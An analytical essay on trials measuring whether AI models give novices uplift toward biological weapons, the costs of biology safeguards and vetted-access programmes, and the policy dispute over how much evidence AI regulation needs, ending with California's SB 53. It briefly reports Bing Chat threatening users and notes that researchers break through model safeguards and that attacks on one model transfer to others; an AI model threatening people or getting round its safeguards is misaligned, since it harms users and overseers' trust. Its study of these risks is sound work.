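Early trials gave the companies little evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, and neither found significant uplift. Also in 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot with eight people, which it describes in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The tasks were fairly basic, so there was little room for AI to help.

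Anthropic's 2025 trial gave a different result. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with access to Claude 4 models, with safeguards removed, scored higher than those with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* gives the uplift as 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4. The 2026 Report appears to rely on this trial when it cites a "real-world uplift study" that found substantial assistance. That description overstates how realistic the trial was, because participants only wrote plans. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies that leave out practical skill and access to materials.

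The laboratory evidence came in February 2026, fifteen days after the 2026 Report, which had noted that an industry-funded trial had not yet published its results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on ordinary laboratory tasks chosen as a proxy for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

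Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

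Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results slightly favour AI. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and more of them grew cells successfully (69% against 55%), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this calculation after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

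AI made a much larger difference to work done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Participants knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the questions online, but these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

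| Trial | Participants and task | Compared with | Result for the AI group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 people, basic laboratory work | Internet | No uplift seen | Not given |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Written plans, up to 2 days | Internet | 2.53-fold (Opus 4) | Not given |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices, 8 weeks in a laboratory | Internet | 0.79 times the completion rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |
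| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices, computer tasks, up to 13 hours | Internet | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |

These results suggest that AI helps beginners much more with knowledge and planning than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws a similar conclusion and adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers.

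### Whether later evidence supported the decision

The laboratory trial directly tested the models in question. Its participants could use Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 with the safety classifiers switched off, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. A company that waited for proof of danger would have found none in the results and released Opus 4 without ASL-3, whereas one that wanted to rule out the danger first would have kept the safeguards, because the interval includes a doubling. The trial did not show that Opus 4 needed its protections, but it also did not contradict Anthropic's statement in May 2025 that the company did not know whether they were needed.

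The result is weaker evidence about newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. One task depended on a choice participants made at the computer before the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials. The notebooks show that only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Much of the failure came before the practical stage, and the AI models had often given wrong advice. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find greater uplift.

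This is a plausible reason to expect more uplift, but it does not measure any. Nobody knows how many of the people who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway. The analysis came from the research institute RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Anthropic consulted on ASL-3. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, also argues that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence to rely on. The trial only partly supports this, since novices grew cells more successfully than expected but did worse than expected on the harder tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

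Anthropic made a stronger claim in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August. It said its assessments showed that Claude Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to a malicious actor. If that is right, Anthropic introduced the safeguards about a year before a model arrived that plainly needed them, and it spent that year learning to run them. This is the best argument for the early decision, but it depends on Anthropic's own assessment, and the August post gives no trial results that outsiders could check.

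Better trials have been slow to follow. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection reported a small study of novices in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. The participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, another developer's model, rather than with the internet. This kind of comparison can show whether a release adds to the danger from existing models, but not how great that danger already is. Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

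Evidence of actual attempts is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the people it blocked were scientists who had hidden the purpose of their research, and Anthropic was unsure of their aims. One wanted help with a grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus. The 2025 thresholds and most of the trials concern novices. If trained scientists are the more likely to misuse AI, a trial that finds no benefit for novices provides little evidence about the risk from scientists.

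### The cost of blocking, and access for vetted scientists

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, and questions about a dangerous virus may come from someone developing a vaccine. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life science research special access program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. For the general public, it trains its models to explain sensitive biology in outline, without detailed steps.

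The downside of acting early was greatest with Fable 5. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with safeguards that passed riskier requests to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic later said it had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including many about symptoms and test results. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, so most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard.

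Anthropic corrected that mistake in about two months, much faster than a legislature could have amended a law. But a company can weaken a useful safeguard just as quickly. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 safeguards from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

The August update did not help professional biologists, because Fable 5 still blocked work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. This made it unusable for drug development. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results from the Mythos and Opus models and acknowledges that such research was "currently blocked" in the company's most capable model. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much research this delayed, so outsiders cannot weigh the delay against the risk the block was meant to reduce.

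The companies' main answer is to give vetted users a less restricted version. Anthropic allowed for this from the start, with exemptions for some customers under ASL-3 in May 2025. By November 2026 it was selling the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that pass a check. Biologists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. On one broad test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. This small average loss falls on the few people whose work the safeguards cover.

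OpenAI runs a similar scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. It reviews their security and planned work, and still blocks some requests after granting access. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* presents trusted access as a way to strengthen defences as well as to spare researchers trouble.

Vetting allows a company to keep strict safeguards for the public without shutting out every biologist. It suits large institutions better than independent researchers or small laboratories, which may have no existing relationship with the company. Companies also have to consider cases like those Anthropic reported in September, where the suspicious users were scientists, because checking that a laboratory is genuine does not establish what its staff intend to do.

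These precautions cover only the developers who take them. Users can remove many safeguards from open-weight models, and specialised biological AI tools often have none. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

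## The dispute over how much evidence regulation needs

Anthropic and OpenAI could add safeguards on weak evidence because each decision bound only the company that made it, whereas a law binds a whole industry and is harder to undo. Since 2024, researchers, investors and politicians have argued about how strong the evidence of a danger should be before a government legislates. Some want a high standard, to avoid serious mistakes. Others reply that a high standard keeps governments from getting the evidence, because developers hold much of it and may release it only if a law makes them.

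### The 2024 call for evidence-based policy

The dispute grew out of a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that a major law could do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risk. They did not say which policies count as highly committal, or how high the standard should be.

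Most of their text is about how to get better evidence. They wanted more research on risks, more openness from developers, an early-warning system, better technical defences and less division among AI researchers. They thought transparency requirements for advanced models would help, and that a register of capable models might. They also asked researchers to measure "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If an attacker can find the same instructions with a search engine, restricting AI protects nobody. The biology trials that compared AI users with people who had only the internet measured marginal risk.

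Bommasani and colleagues ended by proposing a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. This would in effect be a set of if-then commitments for AI policy.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wanted governments to hold back further. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks, and that discussion of those risks was still largely hypothetical. As an investor in AI, he had an obvious interest in this conclusion. He had acknowledged this a few days earlier, according to Fortune (2024), saying that a venture capitalist should be a voice in the debate but "should not drive the conversation", and that he had driven it during the debate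 over the California bill.

### Why a high standard can keep evidence hidden

The main reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, came from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell in February 2025. The two camps are close in some ways, since Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani both helped to write the 2025 Report. Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that demanding it can be circular. A law could require developers to disclose some of what only they know. If legislators will not pass that law until they have strong evidence of danger, the companies keep the information and the evidence stays weak.

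Companies have legal as well as commercial reasons to keep quiet about their products' dangers. Lawyers commonly advise them not to put these dangers in writing, because an opponent can use the documents in court, including an engineer's email reporting a flaw. Without a general duty to keep such records, a developer that investigates its own risks may expose itself to more liability than one that does not.

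Casper and colleagues also think that the published evidence is biased, for several reasons:

- **Disclosure is selective.** In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what had caused it.
- **Some harms are easier to measure.** Researchers can readily test whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group. Subtler associations often survive the training that removes such statements, and they are harder to detect.
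- **New kinds of disaster leave no record.** The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings.
- **Researchers have their own priorities and paymasters.** A review of 100 influential machine-learning papers found far more emphasis on performance than on users' rights or ethics. Most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

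All of these biases would make AI look safer than it is. Casper and colleagues do not consider pressures in the other direction. For example, organisations set up to study catastrophic risks have an interest in finding them. A legislature should therefore expect the published evidence to be incomplete, but it cannot assume that the missing evidence would always show AI to be more dangerous.

The circularity argument is stronger for evidence that companies already have, such as internal test results, than for effects that nobody has measured. A disclosure law would not have shown whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory, because researchers first had to run the trial. Some evidence also comes out without a legal requirement, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic, but developers then choose which parts the public sees.

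### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues draw a warning from past debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries promoted research that cast doubt on the danger and then said that the science was too unsettled for governments to act. To show how familiar the language is, they ask readers to guess the subjects of three quotations. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third quotation comes from a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the California AI bill.

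They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run the company's campaign of doubt and later broke with it. Green wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The resemblance is a reason to ask who is calling for more evidence and what they stand to gain, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. In 1977, a maker of the sweetener saccharin could have made the same argument against a cancer warning, and later research would have proved the company right. All the industries in these examples were wrong about the danger, so the examples can't show how often such objections are justified.

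The closer parallel with AI is that companies held the evidence. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change while anticipating severe harm in their internal reports. A duty to disclose those reports would have helped governments even if nobody yet knew which restrictions to impose. The precedents therefore support early disclosure rules more strongly than early bans.

### Fifteen goals and seven jurisdictions

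Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence and usually cost much less.

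They propose 15 goals, an agenda for what they call evidence-seeking policy. A government would set up an institute to study AI risks and evaluate systems. Developers would register their most advanced models and document nine things in all, counting the registration itself:

- the registration of each model, whether or not the company releases it
- the model's intended uses and basic facts such as its scale
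- the company's own risk assessments
- risk assessments by an independent party
- plans to reduce risks to society
- monitoring of use and effects after release
- security measures
- computing resources
- any procedures for shutting a system down

The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and the authorities would see them in full. Courts could compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. The last three goals are to have AI-generated content labelled, whistleblowers protected and serious incidents reported promptly.

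Casper and colleagues then checked seven jurisdictions against the list. Adding up their ratings gives the following picture for February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
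| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had met only one goal, the research institute. Only the European Union had adopted rules on monitoring after release and on reporting incidents, and no government had given courts the power to compare developers' records. The ratings describe laws as written and count every goal equally, so they show which governments had asked for information but not how much those governments had learned. They also predate California's disclosure law.

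These rules differ in how much they burden companies. Casper and colleagues say that if a registration threshold catches the wrong company, the company does some unnecessary paperwork, and they call this risk "practically negligible" compared with the possible harms from AI. That seems right for registration. An independent risk assessment takes more money and time, and may delay a release. Allowing records to be compared in court adds a larger burden, because a developer whose precautions look weaker than its rivals' could lose a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues intend this, since they want companies to compete on safety. But a paperwork rule would then influence what developers do, much as a substantive rule does.

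They answer two objections. The first is that the requirements would be a burden, and they reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. The second is that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation, and they reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded legislators. That reply assumes legislators read the information well. A company could reasonably fear that one alarming but unrepresentative test result would lead to a bad law.

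### The *Science* paper of July 2025

In July 2025, all 17 signatories of the 2024 call and three new colleagues published a revised version of their case in *Science*. They responded to the evidence dilemma, as Bengio and colleagues had stated it, by arguing that governments "should not remain idle" and that policy can itself speed up the production of evidence.

The group made six recommendations:

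- **Testing before release.** Governments should encourage developers to test their models and to work with outside evaluators, who should say how much time and access they had and whether they were free to publish bad results.
- **Disclosure.** Major companies should tell governments, and especially the public, more about their safety practices.
- **Monitoring after release.** Governments should collect reports of harm, as the US cybersecurity agency does for cyber incidents. Nobody has yet settled what counts as an AI incident or who must report it.
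- **Protection for outside researchers.** To measure how easily people could misuse a model, researchers often have to break through its safeguards, which violates most companies' terms of service. A legal "safe harbour" would protect those who do this in good faith and report what they find.
- **Defences with good evidence behind them.** To prevent a biological attack, for example, a government can regulate the companies that sell the materials. This helps whether or not AI makes the attack easier.
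- **Work towards scientific consensus.** Researchers do not even agree on what evidence would show that AI adds to the danger from biological weapons.

The *Science* paper does not repeat the 2024 text's demand for "a high evidentiary standard" before committing to policy. It also cites Casper and colleagues and acknowledges that the tobacco industry used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. Casper and colleagues had criticised the 2024 text for not listing the commercial ties of five signatories, including a Meta vice-president and several founders of AI companies. The *Science* paper lists many such ties.

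The two groups still differ on some points. Casper and colleagues want governments to require testing, while the *Science* group wants them to encourage it. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power or cost as the best measure available until governments can evaluate models well, but the *Science* group warns against relying on them alone. The *Science* group also keeps its analysis centred on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues point out that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so a government that waits for a firm estimate may wait indefinitely.

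The *Science* paper proposes stronger protection for outside researchers than Casper and colleagues do, as they would only have developers document what protection they offer. The paper has no equivalent of their proposals on whistleblowers, shutdown procedures or comparing companies in court. But both sides now hold that weak evidence is a reason to make companies disclose more, so the remaining dispute is mainly about rules that restrict what developers can do.

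### The case for a high standard

Some critics reject the dilemma outright. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a website for people who want to use evidence to do as much good as possible), attacks the 2025 Report for treating action on insufficient evidence as a serious option. The writer argues that much of the case for urgent action on AI consists of stories, or of predictive models whose hidden assumptions decide the result. The post compares these to local politicians' forecasts for a railway, which are optimistic or pessimistic depending on which side the politicians are on.

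People also treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Rapid progress on coding tests, for example, shows little about progress on other work. This criticism is fair, and Naam's comparison of benchmark results with work inside OpenAI and Google supports it.

The post's main policy argument is that money for acting on AI could go instead to a problem with a proven remedy. The writer offers this as a third option in reply to defenders of early action, who often say that doing nothing is also a choice. A participant in the discussion added that someone who compares many causes and picks the one with the highest estimated benefit will tend to pick one whose benefit is overestimated. The overestimate is likely to be largest where the evidence is weakest, so speculative causes need a heavy discount before anyone compares them with proven ones.

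Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar argument to governments in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival, may come too late. But governments must set priorities, and they spend little effort on the risk of an alien invasion. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes, so an expert who puts the chance of one at 10% may be making a guess look like a measurement. A government that restricted a whole industry on that basis could not justify the decision to the people it harmed.

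Legislators have limited time, so a long debate about losing control of AI can delay the help that victims of AI-made fraud and fake intimate images need now. Existing law covers much of this harm. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* proposes that agencies enforce criminal, civil rights and consumer protection law against people who misuse AI, and that legislators add new laws only where existing ones fall short and the marginal risk is clear.

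Participants who replied on the forum made three main points. The first was that the writer had set a burden of proof without defending it. They argued that when evidence is weak, keeping the status quo is not an evidence-based policy either, and a government should make the best decision it can with what it has. The second was that critics had no neutral test of what counts as evidence, since peer-reviewed studies also often fail to replicate. The third was that some resources have to go to an uncertain question before anyone can answer it. One participant's example of a policy that would do this was outside audits for companies that train models above a certain computing budget.

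The post also misreads the Report on one point. The passage it quotes contrasts "limited" with "stronger" evidence and gives both sides of the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues did not claim that policy needs no evidence or recommend acting on little evidence.

The argument about alternative uses of money is strong for a charity, which can spend each pound only once, but weaker for a legislature. A law that makes developers report incidents takes some parliamentary time and agency staff, but it leaves almost all of the budget for proven remedies. It would also produce data on fraud and fake images, for which the 2026 Report found no systematic figures. Not everyone who asks for more evidence wants action on present-day harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, who said there was not enough evidence of AI discrimination to justify new policy on that either.

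Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existential risks from AI are impossible to estimate, but they also think that policies to restrict AI could increase those risks. As one reader commented, someone who believes the first claim cannot be confident of the second. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most convincing against costly measures that make sense only if catastrophe is likely. They do not object to policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, and Narayanan signed both the 2024 call and the *Science* paper. Even the forum post accepts more research and general crisis preparation, as in Finland, where the state plans to keep critical services running in any emergency.

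### What the record of false alarms shows

Both sides appeal to experience with other technologies. They disagree mainly about the precautionary principle, which in its common form holds that governments may act against a possible serious harm before science has established it. Critics say this leads to many unnecessary rules. Supporters often cite a European Environment Agency review of 88 supposed false alarms, which found that only four were actually false alarms.

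For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", looked through websites and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted and there was later "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their full list divides as follows.

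| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
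| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The reviewers upheld four of the critics' 88 complaints, or 4.5%. This is not the share of precautionary rules that prove unnecessary, because Hansen and Tickner did not start from a list of such rules. The result also depends on how one treats the 32 unresolved cases. The reviewers classed another 32 cases as either real dangers or false alarms, and the four make up one in eight of those.

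The definition leaves out much of what critics worry about. A regulator can respond to a real but small danger with a rule that costs far more than the harm it prevents. Hansen and Tickner would not count this as a mistake, because the danger was real. In the evidence dilemma's terms, they looked for unnecessary measures, not ineffective or harmful ones. They admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

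The reviewers nevertheless conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with cases where governments acted too late. The evidence cannot support that comparison. The agency's earlier report, *Late lessons from early warnings*, contained 14 case studies, and its editors had chosen cases in which governments ignored clear early warnings. The first such warning about asbestos, for example, came in 1898. The editors also asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. Comparing the two errors would require a list of all early warnings, including those that governments ignored without any harm following. PreventionWeb went further than the reviewers when it publicised the 2013 finding, saying that a precautionary approach is "nearly always beneficial".

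The review is better evidence about the critics. Nearly a third of the cases they had listed as false alarms were real dangers, including the hole in the ozone layer, global warming and second-hand smoke. This supports Casper and colleagues' point that people should be wary of claims that the evidence is too weak to act on.

The four genuine false alarms were quite different. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as it had the year before. In 1977 it required a cancer warning on saccharin after studies in rats, but the sweetener turned out not to affect people the same way. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria, although studies found it safe for consumers.

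The most expensive error was the swine flu programme of 1976. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, killed one of them, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases and six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came, and the programme cost the federal government over $100 million. Lawsuits probably cost it about as much again.

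Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, since a similar virus had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19. But one member of the expert committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, apparently because its leaders thought distribution would then take too long. Storing the vaccine would have avoided the deaths while keeping open the chance to act. Similarly, a government can build the capacity to test AI models, or draft emergency powers, before it restricts anything.

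Hansen and Tickner also say that regulators can quickly detect over-regulation. This was true of swine flu, because the flu season ended and nobody had caught the virus. Food irradiation is a counterexample, since regulators withdrew permission to irradiate bacon in 1968 and did not approve the treatment for spices until 1983. A mistake is easier to recognise when the feared event is expected by a particular date, and most AI risks have no such date.

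### Who supplies evidence to American regulators

Casper and colleagues fear that industries tend to distort the evidence. If they do, one might expect AI companies to overwhelm regulators with their own studies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), using the written comments that US federal agencies invite before they make rules or issue guidance. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from ten agencies, and used language models to identify the sources each comment cited.

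Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation, and only individuals cited less overall. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses in comments of equal length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which cited about 17 for every 100 websites.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone do not let industry gain control over regulators through superior information. They also think the result conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The sample includes every kind of business, and many may never have called for evidence-based policy. Firms may also leave it to their trade associations to cite legal and official sources, which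 the associations did at two to three times the rate of individual businesses.

Citations are an imperfect measure of evidence. AI developers publish many of their safety results on their own websites, and the researchers could not tell how many of the cited websites were technical reports of this kind. They also left out supplementary documents attached to the comments. A company's most useful evidence may be a test result it has never published, which would not appear in a count of citations.

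About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Just 38 organisations, including businesses, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Around 42% of the research articles that commenters cited had not yet been peer reviewed, with no clear difference between groups. A regulator that insisted on peer-reviewed studies would therefore lose much of the research it receives, from critics of the industry as well as from companies.

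It is unclear how much any of this evidence affects decisions. Many of the 40 proposals have not yet led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether better-sourced comments had more influence. They cite a separate study of 854 federal rules of all kinds, which found that when agencies referred to public comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

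## California: from a vetoed bill to a disclosure law

SB 1047, the California bill behind the 2024 dispute, combined rules that would have produced evidence with rules that would have restricted developers. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. It would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

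A developer whose violation caused harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been roughly $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he would not accept a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not say what this analysis would have to show.

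Newsom also feared that rules for only the largest models would give the public a "false sense of security", according to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in high-risk settings or used sensitive data, and he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. In the dilemma's terms, he expected the bill to be ineffective rather than unnecessary. His objections are hard to satisfy together, because extending the bill to small models would have burdened more companies on evidence he already considered insufficient.

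### What the governor's experts concluded

That month Newsom asked three experts to help California find a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had led the 2024 call for evidence-based policy.

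Bommasani and colleagues quote the 2025 Report's statement of the evidence dilemma. They conclude that the gaps in evidence are a reason for "evidence-generating policy", their name for evidence-seeking policy, and do not choose between acting and waiting. Their report takes no position on any particular bill.

The group first widens what counts as evidence. A government need not see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm, they write, so it can also rely on theory, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies. This standard is lower than the one the 2024 call seemed to set. But the nuclear example makes prediction look easier than it is for AI, because physicists had a well-tested theory of what a bomb would do, whereas the group itself describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

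The group's main historical case is the internet. Its early designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976 researchers were warning about weak computer security, and one article documented 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and they became expensive to fix once businesses depended on the network.

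Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the chance to act easily does not last. The case illustrates Collingridge's dilemma well, but it supports a different remedy from theirs. Researchers had published the weaknesses years before the worm, so the internet needed a requirement to build secure systems rather than more disclosure. Their examples of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which hid what they knew, fit their proposals better.

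The strongest evidence for disclosure came from the AI companies. In the months after the veto, OpenAI and Anthropic published their warnings about biological weapons, and Google reported an early-warning result for cyberattacks. By waiting, the state had therefore gained better evidence, as Newsom might have hoped. But it had this evidence only because the companies chose to publish it, and no law required them to keep doing so.

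### What the group proposed

The group wanted more public information about how companies acquire training data, manage safety, protect their models from theft and test them before release, and about how people use the models across the economy. It relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on what they disclose. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce them and 15% for the effects of models in use.

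Companies can disclose only what they know, so the group also wanted outsiders to do more assessment. Thousands of independent researchers can look for flaws that a company's own staff would miss, and the group supported a legal safe harbour for them, as the *Science* paper did a month later. The group also wanted a way to pass warnings between developers, because a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

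Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts. An engineer who reveals that a company released a model without following its own safety policy may be reporting something legal. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggested protecting a wider range of reports made in good faith. They also asked whether contractors should be protected, which would improve accountability but require companies to set up more reporting channels.

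For incidents, they recommended compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The definition of an incident should start narrow, so that officials would not miss serious cases among many trivial ones, and agencies should review it often and perhaps have the power to widen it. The group acknowledged that even compulsory systems miss some incidents because people don't report them, and that such systems can be expensive to run. The federal cybersecurity agency's scheme was expected to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

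The group advised against basing thresholds on general measures of company size, which could miss a small developer with a powerful model, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch a large firm that was only experimenting with AI. It also advised against using training compute alone, though compute could serve as an easy first filter. Whatever measure a legislature chose, the group wanted officials to be able to replace it as well as adjust the number.

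### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first, SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The new law does not ban the release of dangerous models or require a shutdown mechanism.

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

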